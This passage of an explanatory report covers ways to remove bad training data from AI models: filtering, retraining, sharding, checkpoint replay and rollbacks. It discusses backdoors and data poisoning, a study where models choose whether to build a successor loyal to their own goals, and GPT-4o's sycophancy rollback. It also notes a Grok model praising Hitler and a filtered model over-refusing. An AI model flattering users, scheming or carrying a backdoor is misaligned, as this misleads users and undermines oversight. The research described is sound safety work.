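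The damage also depends on how the operator uses the flagged set. Retraining from scratch loses only the clean examples that the search flagged by mistake. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights those examples rely on, which the model may need for similar pictures. For this reason, dampening lost considerably more accuracy than retraining in Li and colleagues' tests. Goel and colleagues assumed that every identified image was bad, so their 8.9-point loss excludes the effect of false positives.

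Discarding good data does not always make a model worse. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a public collection of conversations, of which about 2 to 3 per cent were toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they kept only the 5 per cent of examples that the fast filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for instructions and only 0.8 for evil, even though most of the discarded data was harmless. A model that has already gained its abilities in pretraining may need few examples to learn to follow instructions.

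The overall score can be good even when the filter has removed rare material, such as the only sentence about corncrakes, or legitimate uses of a filtered word such as "frog". Before retraining, an operator can check a random sample of the flagged records by hand and compare how much the filter would remove from each topic or group.

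## What does retraining from scratch on cleaned data achieve, and at what cost?

If an operator deletes every bad record and trains a new model from fresh weights on the rest, the deleted records cannot directly shape the new weights, because no training step uses them. This guarantee holds for any kind of model, and nobody has to work out where the old model stored what it had learned.

The guarantee covers the deleted records but not the patterns in them, which the remaining data may also teach, as with the biased hiring decisions, or allow the model to infer. If an operator deletes every page that gives a politician's age but keeps pages with her date of birth, the new model can still learn her age. Even traces of a pattern can be enough for a model to learn it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model,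 picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. The old model's mistakes can also survive in any remaining data that it wrote or selected.

Retraining also removes anything useful that the model learned only from the deleted data. *Position* gives the example of a developer who trains a model on another model's mathematical solutions without permission and must later remove them. A properly retrained model should be only as good at mathematics as the remaining data can make it. It may also give plausible but wrong answers on topics where the relevant data was deleted, since deleting facts does not train a model to answer "I don't know" when asked about them.

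### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

The clearest evidence on large language models comes from experiments that train matched models from scratch, some on all the data and some on a filtered version. Several of these experiments removed dangerous knowledge rather than errors, but they show how much removing data before training changes the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The researchers wanted the models to know little about biology relevant to weapons, and tested this with harmless questions on related topics. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A milder version ran a small classifier on those documents and kept some of the harmless ones. The researchers repeated some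 of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

On questions with four possible answers, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent and the strictly filtered one 35.4. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36.3 and 24.4, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. Multiple-choice questions often contain clues that help a model without the relevant knowledge. In the original question set, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers had dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. The average score on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

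O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguard they tested for comparison, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed.

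They could still be taught it, however. The researchers point out that their attack of 10,000 training steps was not very large in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Good training text may be harder to get, since the attack's dataset and the tests made with it cost over $200,000.

The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An operator who purges a document from the training data therefore also has to remove it from any collection the model searches when answering.

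In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found a smaller effect. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would again score 25. Filtering thus removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

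A filter that did well in testing failed in practice. When the researchers tested their classifiers on AI-written documents, the most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions. But when they added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the test documents. An operator therefore has to test the retrained model as well as the filter.

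Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so a document could lose a few medical phrases and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, so filtering may work better on larger models, although today's biggest models are far larger than any they tested.

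The models trained on filtered data often answered medical questions anyway, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Inaccurate filters could still work if the researchers set them to delete more text, including more harmless text. Stricter filtering might not prevent a backdoor, since a few hundred poisoned documents that get past the filter can be enough to create one.

### Changing how a model behaves

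Training text also includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose similar behaviour. They used models of the same size as O'Brien and colleagues' and wrote 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

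The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For a second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human characters, about 9 per cent of pretraining documents. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article-based questions but not from the textbook-based ones.

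| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model had a weak preference for good behaviour. Removing text about AI strengthened that preference, but adding good examples without deleting anything strengthened it much more. Many of those examples described an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it. The filtered model had seen almost no text about such situations, whether the AI behaved well or badly.

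Much of the difference remained after later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models identically, including on examples of safe answers, and then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model with good examples.

These small models chose between two written options, which is very different from working as an AI agent. The researchers could do only one training run per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly much more widely.

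### When bad data makes a model easier to correct

Removing bad text can have a hidden drawback. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with about a billion weights on C4, a filtered collection of web text, mixed with text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent, training two models for each mixture.

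The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt that asked for respectful answers and with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it writes. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text to models trained with 10 per cent. An automatic rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100, and prediction error measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

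| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, no 4chan | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

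Without correction, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. After each type of correction, however, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained on clean data. Strong steering harmed its general ability more than the clean model's, but weak steering did much less damage and still left it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model. The benefit from steering peaked at about 10 per cent 4chan text and then shrank.

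Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a network represents a concept, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its activations. A network has to represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

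where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

Steering pushes the activations away from the toxic direction. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with a harmless concept, a push of 10 units also shifts the harmless concept by 8. With an overlap of 0.2, the shift is only 2, so the operator can push harder before the model's other abilities degrade. Li and colleagues suggest that a concept that is rare in the training data has a more entangled direction because it occupies little space in the network.

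They demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When the researchers made rare patterns more common in the training data, those patterns became less entangled. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers recognised toxic text from the activations slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained without any. This fits the explanation but does not measure the overlap between concepts.

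### Whether the two findings conflict

O'Brien and colleagues filtered data to limit what a model knows, while Li and colleagues studied how easily an operator can correct a model's behaviour. Their experiments are most alike before any correction, and at that stage the model trained on less bad text did better in both.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A model that has never read about a laboratory technique cannot easily reconstruct it, because few documents contain the details. An insult needs no special knowledge, so a model can produce one from ordinary words. Filtering out abuse would therefore leave the model able to insult people but less able to recognise insults. In line with this, the team found that models other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to corrupt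 through fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford found a related difference when they trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model that had never seen the medical terms refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The researchers think it learned to refuse whenever it met unfamiliar words. Refusing unfamiliar words would not work for toxicity, since abusive posts consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. It is also a crude control, because the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

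Tice and colleagues' results complicate the distinction, because filtering improved a tendency in their experiment. Yet they also found an effect close to Li and colleagues'. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra examples of bad AI behaviour chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model, though more often than the model trained on good examples.

The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is still a hypothesis that researchers formed after seeing the results, and none of these experiments tested both in the same models. If it is right, deletion suits planted backdoors as well as dangerous facts, because a model learns a backdoor only from the planted examples. For abuse or prejudice, the operator may do better to keep some examples and train the model against them. But leaving bad data in and doing nothing else gave the most toxic model in Li and colleagues' table.

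### What a large training run costs

Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, which would cost roughly $40,000 at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A leading commercial model costs thousands of times more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch AI stresses that these figures are uncertain and rest partly on vague public statements by xAI.

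Training costs have risen quickly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

Repeating a training run is much cheaper than developing the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments that a developer would not have to repeat to delete some data. The largest companies could afford an occasional rerun. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a run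 at Grok 4's estimated cost would have taken about 5 per cent of that.

Retraining a model like Grok 4 from scratch every month would cost about $5.9 billion a year. Each run would take 246 million chip-hours, or 51 days on 200,000 chips running without a break. Finishing within 30 days would take about 340,000 chips, none of which could be used for a new model in the meantime. A developer may therefore prefer to save the cleaned data for its next model, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and leave the flawed model in service until then. Retraining from a checkpoint can avoid part of the cost if the bad data entered training late.

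The new model then needs its own fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety tests. Results from the old model do not carry over, because the same later training can affect a new base model differently. When Rathi and Radford deleted whole medical documents from a model's training data and then trained it to refuse medical questions, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made the worst-behaved models less likely to choose bad actions, but made the best-behaved model slightly more likely to choose them.

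Retraining can also reduce a model's abilities somewhat, though the losses in these experiments were mostly small. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to medicine. In Tice and colleagues' tests, filtering reduced the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49 to 48 per cent. Adding good examples throughout training reduced the average to 45, and the score on one of the benchmarks, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66 to 55. With only one run per condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

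### The plan to rewrite Grok's training data

In June 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the company would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He said that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage", as The Decoder reported. He also asked users to contribute "divisive facts", which Business Today (2025) describes as statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

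Whether xAI carried out the plan is unclear. Grok 4 came out the following month, but xAI did not disclose its training data or methods, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that in June 2026 Musk announced private tests of Grok 4.5, which uses a new base model with 1.5 trillion weights and extra data from the coding tool Cursor. xAI could have trained the new base model on a rewritten corpus, but the reported announcement does not mention one.

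Other reports from that month suggest more ordinary data problems. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* cites The Information's reporting that the pretraining team had shrunk to fewer than five people, and that an employee had accidentally deleted important training data, losing two to three weeks of work.

Rewriting a corpus takes much more computing than filtering it. By a common rule of thumb, which O'Brien and colleagues also use, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading or writing a token with a finished model takes about two. A model that reads the whole corpus and writes a replacement of the same length therefore uses about four operations per weight for each token, two thirds of what it takes to train a model of the same size on the replacement. Any reasoning about what is true would add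 to this.

The bigger difficulty is that the rewriting model makes mistakes too, so the clean-up helps only if the model is wrong less often than the text it is correcting. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 statements in the corpus are false, and the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of statements, whether they are true or false. On average, it corrects 47.5 of the 50 false statements but makes 47.5 of the 950 true ones false, so the new corpus still contains 50 false statements per 1,000.

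The new errors could also be harder to find. People make different mistakes, so one source often contradicts another, but a single model may make the same mistake in every document it rewrites. The next Grok would then learn the error from a corpus in which nothing contradicts it. xAI could reduce this risk by keeping the original text and checking the changes against it.

Rewriting text also does not reliably change a model's beliefs in the intended way, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they tried to add errors rather than remove them. They had a language model rewrite thousands of biology documents with false information, hoping to weaken their filtered models' knowledge further. This brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail. The researchers suspect that rewriting each document separately did not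 produce a consistent set of false beliefs, and that the extra biology text helped the models guess.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. There is usually an accepted way to check a date or a chemical formula, but often none for "divisive facts", and xAI has a commercial and political interest in some of the answers. In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok, through its standing instructions, to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorised. In July, the day before Grok 4's launch, Grok 3 praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. According to CBS News, xAI responded that it was "training only truth-seeking" and relied on X's users to help it find where training could be improved.

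Users noticed the change to Grok's instructions and the posts about Hitler because both affected what they could see. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a rewritten training corpus unless xAI published it or let independent reviewers compare it with the original. Other developers also disclose little about such choices. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

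## Can retraining be made cheaper with checkpoints and data partitions?

Retraining from scratch repeats every step of training, including those the bad data did not affect. An operator who has saved checkpoints, or trained separate parts of a system on separate data, may be able to keep the results of the unaffected steps and repeat only the others. Operators must prepare for most of these methods before anyone knows which data are bad.

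### Training in shards and slices

Bourtoule and colleagues named their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

1. Split the training data at random into *S* shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Split each shard into *R* slices. Train its model on slice 1 and save a checkpoint, then train on slices 1 and 2 together and save another, and continue until the model has trained on the whole shard.
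4. Send each query to all the models and output the answer with the most votes.

To delete a record, the operator loads the checkpoint saved just before the record's slice entered training and repeats the rest of that shard's training without the record. If the record was in slice 1, the shard's model starts again from fresh weights. The other models were not trained on the record, so they do not change. This is exact unlearning, because the new set of models could have come from the remaining data alone.

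*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves the guarantee for deletion requests that do not depend on the published models. Requests do depend on the models when an operator finds bad records by tracing the system's mistakes, because those mistakes depend partly on how the records happened to fall into shards. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by using a version of the method that draws each shard independently.

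### What one deletion costs

Suppose every stage of a shard's training makes the same number of passes over its data. Stage *i* trains on *i* slices, so it costs *i* units, and the whole shard costs 1 + 2 + … + *R* = *R*(*R* + 1)/2 units. Deleting a record from slice *r* means repeating stages *r* to *R*. Averaged over all slices, this is (2*R* + 1)/(3*R*) of the shard's training. Each shard accounts for 1/*S* of the total, so a random deletion costs on average

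(2*R* + 1) / (3*RS*)

of full training. With 20 shards and 10 slices, that is 21/600, or 3.5 per cent.

Shards alone would cut the computation to 5 per cent of that needed for full retraining. Slices, however many there are, can cut the remainder by at most a third on average, because the last stages take the most computation and the operator nearly always has to repeat them.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices. Deleting 8 records from a set of shopping data was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and deleting 18 from a set of house-number photographs was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. With more than 20 shards, accuracy on simple tasks like these fell by more than 5 points.

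SISA performed much worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of pictures, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Splitting ImageNet into 20 shards leaves each model with about 64 pictures per class instead of about 1,280. Averaging the models' confidence in each label, instead of counting votes, recovered about 4 points in a related test.

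Starting all the models from one that had already trained on other data helped more. When the researchers took a model trained on ImageNet and applied SISA only to its further training on CIFAR-100, splitting the data into ten shards lowered top-five accuracy by less than 1 point. But the guarantee covers only the CIFAR-100 images. A bad picture in ImageNet could affect all ten models, and repeating the training on one shard would not remove the picture's influence.

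### Why a large purge loses the saving

With 20 shards, a random deletion has a 95 per cent chance of missing any given shard. The chance that 60 deletions all miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, so 60 random deletions affect about 95 per cent of the shards. Slicing also saves less retraining when there are many deletions, because each affected model has to restart from the earliest slice that contained a deleted record. The table applies the same arithmetic to 20 shards of 10 slices when the operator deletes the records in one batch.

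| Records deleted | Shards affected | Share of full training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 49% |
| 60 | 95% | 84% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the speed-up ends at about three requests per shard. They designed SISA for people who ask a company to delete their data, estimated that such requests would affect around one record in a million, and explicitly excluded data poisoning. Bad data often comes in larger amounts. If an attacker scattered 250 planted documents at random, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, all 20 shards would almost certainly contain at least one. SISA would still remove them exactly, but would need about as much computation as retraining from scratch.

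Grouping the data by origin can restore the saving when the bad records share a source. If 60 bad records came from one contributor whose data was all in one shard, removing them would require at most 5 per cent of the work of full training, or 0.9 per cent if they were all in that shard's last slice. The voting method that trains each classifier on a different period has a similar advantage when the bad data arrived within a short time.

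Bourtoule and colleagues simulated deletion requests from users in three countries, with people in one country ten times as likely to request deletion as those in the largest. They sorted the records by likelihood of deletion and grouped those most likely to be deleted in small shards. The model then had to be retrained on fewer records, but its accuracy was 94.4 per cent, compared with 95.7 per cent for random shards. They also warn that people whom a model treats unfairly may be more likely to request deletion, and that grouping their data could make the model's predictions less fair.

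SISA is also awkward for large language models. With 20 shards, each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and every query would have to run through all 20 models.

### Replaying a recorded training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and makes its training repeatable. During the original run, the system logs the records in each small batch and their order, the random seed, and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. To delete records, the operator loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them entered training and repeats the logged steps from there, replacing each deleted record with a blank example that has no effect on the weights.

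Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that blanked out the same records, and every weight matched bit for bit in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The replay never needed the deleted text. However, both runs used much of the same code, so a shared bug could have gone unnoticed.

"Exact" here means only that the replay reproduces the original run with gaps where the deleted records were. If the operator instead packs the remaining records into new batches, the weights come out slightly different, although neither version learns from the deleted records. Any retraining from a clean checkpoint on clean data also gives a model that the remaining data could have produced. The log is useful mainly because it lets an auditor repeat the run and check the result.

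Replaying training from a checkpoint saves little when the bad records are scattered. If training passes through the data once, removing a single record at a random position means repeating half the run on average, even with a checkpoint just before it. For *m* random records, the average share repeated is about *m*/(*m* + 1), or 95 per cent for 20 records. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5 per cent of the data from the largest model's run, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original. In a smaller model, when the deleted records were all in the later part of training, the replay covered only 41 per cent of the steps.

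An operator can therefore reduce the retraining a future purge requires by training on the least trusted sources last. Training often follows this order already. Xiao and Aranguri could start their repair of OLMo 2 from a late checkpoint because the faulty pairs entered training only in a later stage.

The log for the largest model took up 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. At the price of $0.026 per gigabyte per month that Bourtoule and colleagues quoted in 2019, a hundred checkpoints of that size would cost about $29 a month to store.

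Reproducibility is harder to achieve. Abdullah X used one chip at a time, with fixed software versions and settings, and has not shown that replay is exact for large models, which train on thousands of chips. At that scale, the order in which the system combines the chips' results can change rounding. Abdullah X also logged only further training of existing models, so a replay could not remove anything from their pretraining.

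### Rewinding without a clean checkpoint

Sometimes every saved checkpoint was trained on the bad data. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) goes back to an early checkpoint in this case, trains it on the remaining data, and adds random noise to the final weights. The idea is that early in training, a model that has seen the bad data is still close to one that has not, so the noise can hide the small difference between them.

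Their guarantee is approximate, but it sets a mathematical limit on that difference. For any possible set of final weights, let *P* be the chance that this method produces weights in the set, and *Q* the chance for a model retrained without the deleted data and given the same kind of noise. The method guarantees that

*P* ≤ e^*ε* *Q* + *δ*,

and the same with *P* and *Q* swapped. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is close to zero, neither chance can exceed the other by more than about 11 per cent. Going back further requires less noise, and going all the way back to the start is ordinary retraining with no noise at all. Deleting a larger share of the data requires more noise.

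Mu and Klabjan tested this on a small network that classified the faces of 100 celebrities by gender. To remove some of the celebrities, they went back through 74 per cent of the training steps and added a fixed amount of noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.953 on test pictures, compared with 0.984 after full retraining without noise. On the removed celebrities' pictures it scored 0.900, against 0.946 for the retrained model. A lower score on deleted data can therefore reflect general damage to the model as well as successful removal.

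If nobody saved a checkpoint, the method can reconstruct one by solving for the earlier weights one step at a time. The proof assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, which is impractical for large models, and the researchers used batches in their experiments instead.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use a clean checkpoint without repeating the training that followed it. They fine-tune the old checkpoint on the bad data alone and record how each weight changes. If *θ*₀ is the checkpoint, *θ*₁ the result of this fine-tuning and *θ* the final model, the corrected weights are

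*θ* − *α*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀),

where *α* controls the size of the correction. The cost depends on the amount of bad data instead of the length of the original run.

This is approximate unlearning, with no guarantee. Like the subtraction in the earlier single-weight example, it can miss the bad data's effect on later steps. In tests that included removing false facts about well-known people and things, the method was competitive with existing ones and often better. It could work even when the checkpoint came hundreds of billions of tokens before the bad data, although closer checkpoints worked better.

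### Models with removable parts

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FlexOlmo, a language model that stores what it learns from different datasets in separate parts. They first trained a shared model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text. For each of seven other datasets, such as news, code and Reddit posts, they copied some of the model's layers and trained the copy on that dataset alone, leaving the shared weights unchanged. The result is a mixture of experts, a model in which a router chooses which parts, or experts, process each token. The operator can remove a dataset by deleting its expert.

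With all its experts, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts scored 46.3 with the same computing power and 51.5 with twice as much, which was enough to train on all the data. Removing the news expert made FlexOlmo worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

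If the experts are simply combined, removing one fully removes the influence of its own dataset, because no other weights were trained on that data. Shi and colleagues also describe an optional step that tunes the router with all the experts in place, which might leave a slight trace of a removed expert in the router's other settings. Skipping this step lowered the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

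FlexOlmo suits an operator who wants to drop a whole data source. If someone plants a few hundred documents in the news data, the operator must give up the news expert or train a new one on the cleaned data. Training a new expert takes 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed. If the planted documents are in the public web text, removing an expert won't fix the problem, because every expert started from the public model.

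Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, work with much smaller units. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia so that an operator could switch off any one of about 6 million articles. Each modified layer has 500 neurons that are active for every article and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article uses its own random set of 100. Facts found in only one article tend to settle in that article's neurons, because training on other articles disturbs them less there. Facts that many articles repeat settle in the shared neurons.

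To test removal, the researchers switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept facts that also appeared in other articles. Its results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Some facts survived in both models because they could be inferred from other text.

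Switching off neurons leaves their weights in place, so someone with a copy of the model could switch them on again. The operator can instead set the weights to zero, but each neuron in the pool serves about one article in 80. Deleting 80 random articles this way would erase about 63 per cent of the pool, which would probably damage many other articles.

The same design that makes the method work well for isolated facts could make it less effective against planted patterns. If an attacker repeats a backdoor across hundreds of articles, the model may store it in the shared neurons, where switching off those articles would not remove it. The operator could avoid this by treating all the attacker's articles as one source during training, but would have to know in advance that they belonged together.

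Other designs are meant to remove broader abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a single modular training run can closely match the abilities of models trained on filtered data, at several model sizes. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) puts dangerous knowledge in removable experts, but on the base model it also applies a light round of approximate unlearning after removing them. Neither paper shows exact removal of particular records.

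### The GPT-4o rollback

The quickest way to use a checkpoint is to roll back to it, because this needs no new training. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

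The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

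OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that could simply mean they enjoyed being flattered. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

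OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the full update for about three days before the rollback started, and ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

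The rollback completely removed the update's effect on the weights, because the restored version had not been trained with it. It also removed the update's improvements, and it did not show which change had caused the problem. OpenAI said only that each may have contributed.

It also did not show that the restored version was free of sycophancy. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but neither account gives a measurement. The company's earlier concerns about GPT-4o suggest that the model may have been somewhat sycophantic before the update.

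A rollback also leaves stored data unchanged. Users may have upvoted many flattering answers during those few days, and a later model could learn the same habit from those ratings unless OpenAI excluded them or gave them less weight. The company said it would change how it used feedback, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

### Finding a clean checkpoint

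A rollback removes the influence of bad data only if a checkpoint from before the contamination exists and the operator knows that it is clean. OpenAI could tell which version to restore because the behaviour had changed sharply after one update. ChatGPT's goblin habit grew over several releases, so rolling back to a version without it would have sacrificed months of other improvements. In the "Boiling Frog" attack on network detectors, the previous week's detector had already learned from the attacker's traffic, so restoring it would have removed only the influence of the attacker's most recent traffic.

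Operators need to keep checkpoints for longer than it usually takes to discover bad data. If a behaviour persists once it appears, they can use binary search to find the first checkpoint that shows it, which takes about eight tests for 200 checkpoints. But this works only for behaviour they know how to test. An operator who does not know a backdoor's trigger could restore a checkpoint that passes every test and still contains the backdoor.

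## Is it enough to keep training on clean data?

An operator who reports having retrained a model may only have trained it further. That means loading the current weights and continuing with newer or cleaner data, instead of starting from fresh weights. This takes much less compute, but a bad pattern disappears only if the new training happens to undo it.

Further training on clean data can remove nearly all of the effect of bad data. In the earlier example, a single weight moves halfway towards each reading, and a false reading of 110 left it at 33.75. Each further reading of 10 halves the weight's distance from 10, so ten of them bring it to about 10.02. If the weight moved a tenth of the way each time, starting from 33.75, it would still be at about 18.3 after ten such readings.

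The error fades because every clean reading contradicts the false one. But a large network can have many bad patterns that clean data never contradicts. For instance, a spam filter with a backdoor could train on millions of clean emails, none of which contains the trigger.

### How traces of old examples fade

Neural networks forget individual examples as training continues. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They trained two copies of a model, only one of which received a small set of extra examples. They then continued training both copies on the same ordinary data and checked at intervals whether an attacker could still detect the extra examples.

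For speech and language models, the attacker lists all *N* examples that someone could have planted and ranks them by how well the model predicts them. If the planted example comes in at rank *r*, its exposure is

log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*.

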